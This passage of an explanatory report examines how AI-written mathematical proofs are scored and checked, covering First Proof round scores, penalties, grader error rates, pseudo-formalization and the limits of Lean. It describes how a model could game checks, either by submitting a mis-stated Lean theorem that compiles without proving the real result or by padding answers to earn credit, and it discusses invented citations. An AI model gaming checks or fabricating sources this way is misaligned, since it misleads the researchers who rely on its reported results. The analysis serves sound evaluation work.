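| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The simplified total puts Siege ahead of MerLean, although MerLean had one more correct proof. This total is harsher than the real marking, because a submission that fell short of 0.5 could still score close to zero or slightly above it.

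Siege's real total for correctness must have been at least 0.5 and less than 4. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that two problems received full marks from four of the five systems. Humanize had no correct proofs, so Siege must have been one of the four. Its third correct proof scored between 0.5 and 1, each of its two failures scored between −1 and just under 0.5, and the five problems it declined added nothing.

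### What Siege gained or lost by declining

Each of the five problems Siege declined would have scored between −1 and 1 if it had submitted an answer, so submitting all five could have changed its total by anywhere from −5 to 5 points. If each proof had been marked either 1 or −1, submitting would have raised the total if at least three were correct. Two correct proofs and three wrong ones would have lowered it by 1.

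Siege was right on three of the five problems it submitted. If it had been equally successful on the five it declined, submitting them would have raised its simplified total from 1 to 2. But a system that can decline problems should decline those where its confidence is lowest, so we would expect a lower success rate on them. With one correct proof out of five, its total would have fallen to −2, the same as MerLean's.

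Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' account of the round implies that ProofCouncil solved four of the five problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved the fifth, about geodesic boundaries, on which ProofCouncil failed. GPT-6 Astra must also have solved at least one of the other four, since it failed on only three problems in the whole round. Other systems could therefore solve all five problems, but this doesn't show that Siege had found correct proofs and withheld them. The best evidence for that would be an expert's marks for the unfinished arguments that Siege didn't submit.

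The most widely reported result is the number of correct proofs, which First Proof (2026) gives as "up to 9/10" in the headline of its press release. By that count, five unanswered problems score the same as five wrong proofs, so Siege couldn't improve its position by declining to answer, but could by guessing correctly. A penalty is unlikely to discourage guessing if the published ranking doesn't include it.

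The new rules also make it harder to compare the rounds. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second round. If answers needing at most minor revisions count as solved, OpenAI's model went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil gained three, going from six to nine. Jiang, Liang and colleagues advise against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed.

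### Exposition and attribution

The separate marks show that a correct proof may still be hard to read or fail to credit earlier work. ProofCouncil produced nine correct proofs, but only four of its submissions received full marks for exposition, and about a third received a negative average. The referees considered citations adequate in seven of its ten solutions, but in only four of those by GPT-6 Astra on its own, even though Astra could search the web.

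We can't tell from these totals how many of ProofCouncil's solutions were correct, clearly written and properly cited. The number could be anywhere from zero to four, since only four had full marks for exposition. A combined score would hide this too. If each solution received the average of its three marks, a false proof with excellent writing and citations would score (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, while a correct proof with poor writing and no citations could score (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. Few mathematicians would rank the false proof higher. One remedy is to count exposition and attribution only if the proof is correct.

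None of the marks reflects cost. The ProofCouncil harness's ten answers cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's, which cost $36. ProofCouncil produced two more correct proofs and three more solutions with adequate citations.

### How large should the penalty be?

The main objection to penalties is that nothing in mathematics determines their size. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm from an error, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the user. A researcher may lose an afternoon to a wrong lemma if a colleague spots it at once, or a year if nobody does. They answer that an arbitrary threshold still allows objective grading if it is stated in advance.

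Some comparisons hardly depend on the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini on SimpleQA with nearly any penalty. In First Proof's third round, ProofCouncil stays ahead of GPT-6 Astra with every penalty because it had more correct proofs and fewer wrong ones.

The order of the other systems depends more on the penalty. If we again count every submission below 0.5 as wrong, Siege overtakes MerLean once the penalty for a wrong proof exceeds a quarter of a point, and it overtakes GPT-6 Astra once the penalty exceeds 4 points. With a penalty of 9, Siege would have −15 points and GPT-6 Astra −20, while ProofCouncil's single failure would cancel its nine successes. The systems might have declined more problems if they had faced such a penalty. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers would let readers apply whatever penalty suits their purpose.

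Penalties also increase the effect of marking mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses 1 point under ordinary marking. With a penalty of 3, it loses 4 points, because it gets −3 instead of 1. The mistake doesn't affect the score of a model that abstains. A test with as many errors as the first version of FrontierMath could therefore penalise the best models for answering correctly.

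### Useful ideas in failed proofs

A second objection is that a wrong proof can deserve a higher score than no answer. For example, the failed argument about primes goes wrong because 4 times the product of the listed primes, plus 1, may have prime factors of the wrong kind. We can repair it by taking twice the product, squaring it and adding 1. If the list contains only 5, this gives 10² + 1 = 101, which is a prime of the right kind. By a known theorem, every odd prime factor of a square plus 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The new number is odd and none of the listed primes divides it, so the proof now works.

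Somebody who knew that theorem could repair the model's proof in a minute, and the first three steps would have saved them a little work. Yet under the third round's rules the proof could score −1, while a blank page scored 0. A system that presents the construction and states what it can't prove also scores 0. The rules therefore reward honesty over a false claim, but they give no reason to submit a useful fragment instead of nothing.

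A separate mark for useful ideas would address this, but it would be hard to assign because the value of a lemma may become clear only after somebody has finished the proof. Systems could also fill their answers with plausible remarks in case one earns credit, which would again take up the referees' time. To limit this, a test could give credit only for statements that the system has fully proved and that shorten a known proof.

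The correctness mark applies only to the text that a system finally submits, so it may underestimate what the system found along the way. Jiang, Liang and colleagues mention a case from the third round in which ProofCouncil's repeated revisions replaced an argument with a worse one.

Miao and colleagues describe a failed argument that contained a usable idea. Their system was studying how fast a method finds the lowest point of a function, which depends on how sharply the function curves. It first assumed that the curvature stayed below a fixed limit everywhere, but a simple example with exponentially growing curvature disproved this. The system kept a weaker limit that still held near the lowest point. It later showed that the method's steps stay within a region where such a limit applies, so the weaker limit was enough.

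The finished theorem guaranteed the speed they wanted only under a condition that limits how far from the lowest point the method starts. Their task allowed conditional answers, so the theorem counted as a result. If First Proof had asked for the same guarantee without the condition, the theorem would have scored 0 as an acknowledged partial result.

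## Can a machine judge whether a proof is right?

Expert marking is slow, even for textbook-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) needed 48 people with advanced training and more than 1,000 hours to mark about 1,360 model-written proofs, or roughly 45 minutes each. Models write proofs much faster than that. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, one of them 199 pages long. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that producing AI-generated solutions without checking them shifts a great deal of work onto other researchers.

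Two kinds of software can do some of the work of judging proofs. A model grader is a language model that reads an ordinary proof and grades it. A proof checker such as Lean is far more reliable, but it works only on proofs written in its own formal language.

### How far human referees agree

Researchers judge model graders by comparing their marks with human marks, so it matters how much human graders disagree. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs*, two experts independently marked 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85%, and within two points for 94%. Agreement is higher when a proof can only pass or fail. The study cites agreement of about 90% for competitions marked this way.

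The second round of First Proof gives some indication of how far referees agree about proofs in research mathematics. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, left out one weak system, presumably Momus, and kept only the solutions for which all the referees called for major revisions or all found the proof essentially flawless. This left 13 flawed solutions and three correct ones. The editors had also put 13 solutions by the other three systems in their two lowest categories, so the referees seem to have agreed about the seriously flawed proofs. But the editors had called five solutions essentially flawless, and the referees were unanimous on only three.

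Experts can also agree and be wrong. Hard2Verify is a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, and its expert annotators had accepted 42 of them as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and found that five of the 42 were invalid, which another expert confirmed. One solution assumed that if you cut a rectangle into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, the pieces must be parallel strips. A square with one piece across the top and two side by side below it is a counterexample. Another relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

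### Graders that pass flawed proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 problems from ten areas of mathematics, at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and the human experts and seven model graders then marked them from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass. A proof marked 0.9 may leave out a special case or explain a detail badly, but its logic has to be right.

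The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All three graders in the table passed more:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |

"Flawed" proofs are those the human experts failed, and "sound" proofs are those they passed. The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.

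DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but mainly because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly failed about 8%. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes in total, although its pass rate was further from the experts'.

The bias also depends on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', on a scale with a maximum of 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's marks were about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept familiar steps without a full explanation, while the model graders require one.

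Some flaws got past every grader. One proof in abstract algebra had to show that a certain map leaves all rational numbers unchanged, but it assumed this at the crucial step. The human expert gave it 0.5. All seven graders missed the circular argument, and several gave the proof full marks.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 400 of them are flawed. A grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates, which passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails 9% of sound ones, would fail 248 of the flawed proofs and 54 of the 600 sound ones. The reported failure rate would be 30.2%, when the true rate is 40%.

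If we know the grader's two error rates, we can undo the distortion. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *r* the reported one, *a* the share of flawed proofs that the grader passes, and *b* the share of sound proofs that it fails. Then

*r* = *f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*b*

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*r* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

In the example, this is (0.302 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.38 − 0.09) = 0.212/0.53, or 40%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

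A grader that is too lenient on flawed proofs doesn't always make a model look better. The next table gives the reported failure rate for two graders, one like GPT-5.2 Pro and one like Llama 4 Maverick:

| True failure rate | Grader with *a* = 38%, *b* = 9% | Grader with *a* = 75%, *b* = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 11.7% | 3.6% |

When the true failure rate is 20%, the first grader's estimate is nearly right because its two kinds of mistake cancel out. When the true rate is 5%, its estimate is more than double that, because so many of the proofs are sound and it wrongly fails some of them. As models improve, wrongly failing sound proofs matters more and passing flawed ones matters less. The first grader also makes models look more alike, shrinking a gap of 20 percentage points between two models to about 11.

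The correction magnifies errors in the grader's reported rate because we divide by 1 − *a* − *b*. This divisor is 0.53 for the first grader but only 0.225 for the second, so a one-point error in the second grader's reported rate becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected rate. If the grader were no better than a coin toss, the divisor would be zero and we could not calculate a corrected rate.

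A more serious problem is that *a* and *b* have to be measured on proofs similar to the new ones. Suppose the new proofs are all in combinatorics, where the grader passes 60% of flawed proofs. If the true failure rate is 40%, the grader would report a failure rate of 21.4%. Correcting this with the old value of 38% gives 23.4%, which is far too low. The safest approach is to have experts mark a random sample of the new proofs and estimate both rates from that.

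Even a perfect correction gives only the number of flawed proofs and doesn't show which ones they are, so anyone who wants to use a particular proof still needs a better grader.

### Asking a narrower question

More detailed instructions don't seem to be enough. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme, with penalties for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. This is a weak test, though, because the experts had used the first scheme, so there was little reason to expect closer agreement under the second.

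Repeating the same question also has limited value. Nie and colleagues tested a simple voting method, asking a model several times whether a solution was valid and rejecting the solution if enough answers were negative. On research problems, 64 votes worked no better than 16. The methods that helped all gave the model a more specific question.

The olympiad study's method, MABGrader, has a model write the best case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly judges how fair one of these marks is. To choose which mark to examine next, the method takes the average rating of each mark so far and adds a bonus for marks that it has examined less often:

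average rating + *c*√(2 ln *t*/*N*)

Here *t* is the current round, *N* is the number of times the method has examined that mark, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. This directs most of the effort to the marks that could still be chosen. Compared with an earlier grader, MABGrader improved a standard measure of agreement with human marks by 26.4% and reduced the grading error by 14%.

The study planted errors in correct solutions, so the location of each error and the points to deduct for it were known in advance. Models' own errors may be harder or easier to spot. The study measures how closely marks on a scale agree, so its results don't show separately how often flawed proofs are passed and how often sound proofs are failed.

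Barkallah and colleagues instead use a method called pseudo-formalization, in which a model rewrites a proof as a series of small modules in ordinary language, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately. In one solution to an olympiad problem, an early step showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The grader found the mistake when the two claims were side by side in one module.

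They tested the method with GPT-5.5 on the 16 First Proof solutions, in which referees had identified 24 errors:

| | Referees' errors found | Objections that matched a referee's error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model grader | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

The new method found about three more of the 24 errors than the plain grader, with no more false alarms. Running the checks several times raised the share of errors it found to 71%, but hardly helped the plain grader. These figures count errors, not proofs. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched the list.

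Longer texts are harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

Nie and colleagues separate finding an error from confirming it. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. A second step checks one alleged error at a time to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They reason that checking a specific alleged error is easier than searching a long proof for anything that might be wrong.

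They also argue that the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Wrongly rejecting a rare valid proof may lose a discovery, while wrongly passing an invalid one only costs an expert some time. They therefore fix the share of valid solutions that the grader may reject and measure how many invalid ones it catches within that limit. Their research-level test has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected, using the fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b:

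| Valid solutions wrongly rejected | Voting | Finding and confirming separately | With a specially trained confirmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
| At most 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| At most 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |

With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows the grader to reject only one of them. Within that limit, voting leaves experts with about 38 invalid solutions to read. The new method without training leaves about 25, which is still around 40% of the invalid solutions.

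These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues set the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they tested it on. On competition problems, they also tried a cut-off chosen in advance on other solutions, and the method rejected 77.6% of the invalid solutions and 4% of the valid ones (the target was 5%). Humans wrote 17 of the 94 research-level solutions. If most of those are valid, a grader could gain some accuracy just by responding to differences in style.

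With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after corrections.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, theorems that Lean has already checked, or a few basic axioms. If a proof uses a lemma, the lemma needs its own proof in Lean, and citing a paper isn't enough. Anyone can search the file for "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry". Authors can also add an assumption as a new axiom, so a careful reader should have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on.

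Lean can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that the authors meant to prove. Take again the claim that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. We can express it by saying that however large a number *n* we choose, there is a larger prime of this kind. The first line below is a correct version in Lean, and the second contains a mistake:

- `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ p % 4 = 1`
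- `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ p % 4 = 1`

The first line means that for every *n* there is a number *p* that is larger than *n*, is prime and leaves a remainder of 1. The second differs in one symbol, an arrow that means "if … then". It requires only that for every *n* there is a number *p* such that *if* *p* is larger than *n*, then *p* is prime and leaves a remainder of 1. We can always choose *p* = *n*. Since *n* is not larger than itself, the condition is false, and in logic an "if … then" claim with a false condition counts as true.

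Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, because the second statement is true. But that statement is not about primes. A model that can't prove the real theorem could still produce a file with a suitable title, no "sorry" and no errors.

A trained reader would notice the arrow in such a short statement. The risk grows when a statement depends on pages of new definitions, any of which may be slightly wrong. Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with careful review for new problems and software checks for submitted proofs.

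The other limitation is coverage. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Lean's libraries lack much of what research mathematics needs, and that experts can take months or years to translate a research proof into Lean. AI has since made translation much faster, as OpenAI's October release showed.

### OpenAI's 372 results

An unreleased OpenAI model produced the 722 manuscripts, which concern 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, or about 156.

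The Lean proof leaves very little doubt about one of the most important results. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the primes are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. But Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems across the whole collection. This matters particularly for the special cases, where a valid Lean proof might cover less than the problem's name suggests.

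The other 216 or so results had no complete Lean proof at that point. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this error, because the step with the wrong sign would not have compiled. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

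Errors can spread further when one result depends on another. The model's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues listed both as unconfirmed. If either is wrong, the solution fails too, even if the rest of its argument is careful.

The 17 withdrawals and repairs amount to about 2.4% of the manuscripts, which is a minimum because it includes only errors found in the first four days. Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined, though they don't say whether any are from the October release. The difference partly reflects how hard people looked and partly what counts as a failure. All 11 preprints contain real mistakes but none has a false main result, so their failure rate is either 100% or 0%,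 depending on which of these counts as a failure.

Neither figure measures how often the model itself goes wrong. According to Leech and colleagues, the model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results for 372. The unpublished attempts might be failures the model acknowledged, partial results or confident false proofs, and each would imply something different about the model.

### From errors to fabrications

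A flawed proof may contain an invented theorem or only a wrong sign, and most of these methods don't record which. In QEDBench, the lowest mark, 0, goes to proofs that are completely wrong, prove a different statement or rely on "hallucinated facts", and also to missing solutions. Counting the zeros would therefore not show how often proofs contain fabrications, and it would miss fabrications in proofs with higher marks. In First Proof's second round, three solutions passed despite faulty citations.

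Human referees can count fabrications if they write down what is wrong and look up the sources. Their count is a minimum because they can miss some. Hard2Verify's annotators, for example, accepted a solution that relied on a nonexistent theorem.

Graders that describe each error could in principle do this too. Barkallah and colleagues let theirs search the web and told it to check whether each proof uses its cited results correctly. But they report one detection rate for all errors, which doesn't show how detection varies by type of error. A grader might find 90% of wrong signs but only 30% of invented lemmas. Nie and colleagues tell their error-finder not to object when a solution cites a well-known theorem without proving it. That is sensible for ordinary proofs, but it could help an invented theorem with a familiar-sounding name pass.

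Graders also report errors that don't exist, and Nie and colleagues' second step has a separate verdict for these. Such false alarms matter more for fabrications than for errors in general, because fabrications are probably rarer. Suppose 5% of proofs contain a fabrication, and a grader detects 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other proofs. It would report a rate of 8.75%, and more than half of its flags would be false. The correction formula also works here, but only with error rates measured specifically for fabrications, which none of these studies provides.

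Lean gives the clearest answer, but only about whether a formal proof is valid. If Lean accepts a complete proof with no added axioms, the proof can't contain an invented lemma or a calculation that nobody carried out. If a proof fails to compile, however, the cause could be a made-up theorem, a routine gap or a typing mistake, so the share of failed Lean proofs isn't a rate of fabrication either. Lean also doesn't check the accompanying paper, so an author, human or machine, can attach a valid Lean proof to a paper that credits its main lemma to an article that doesn't exist.
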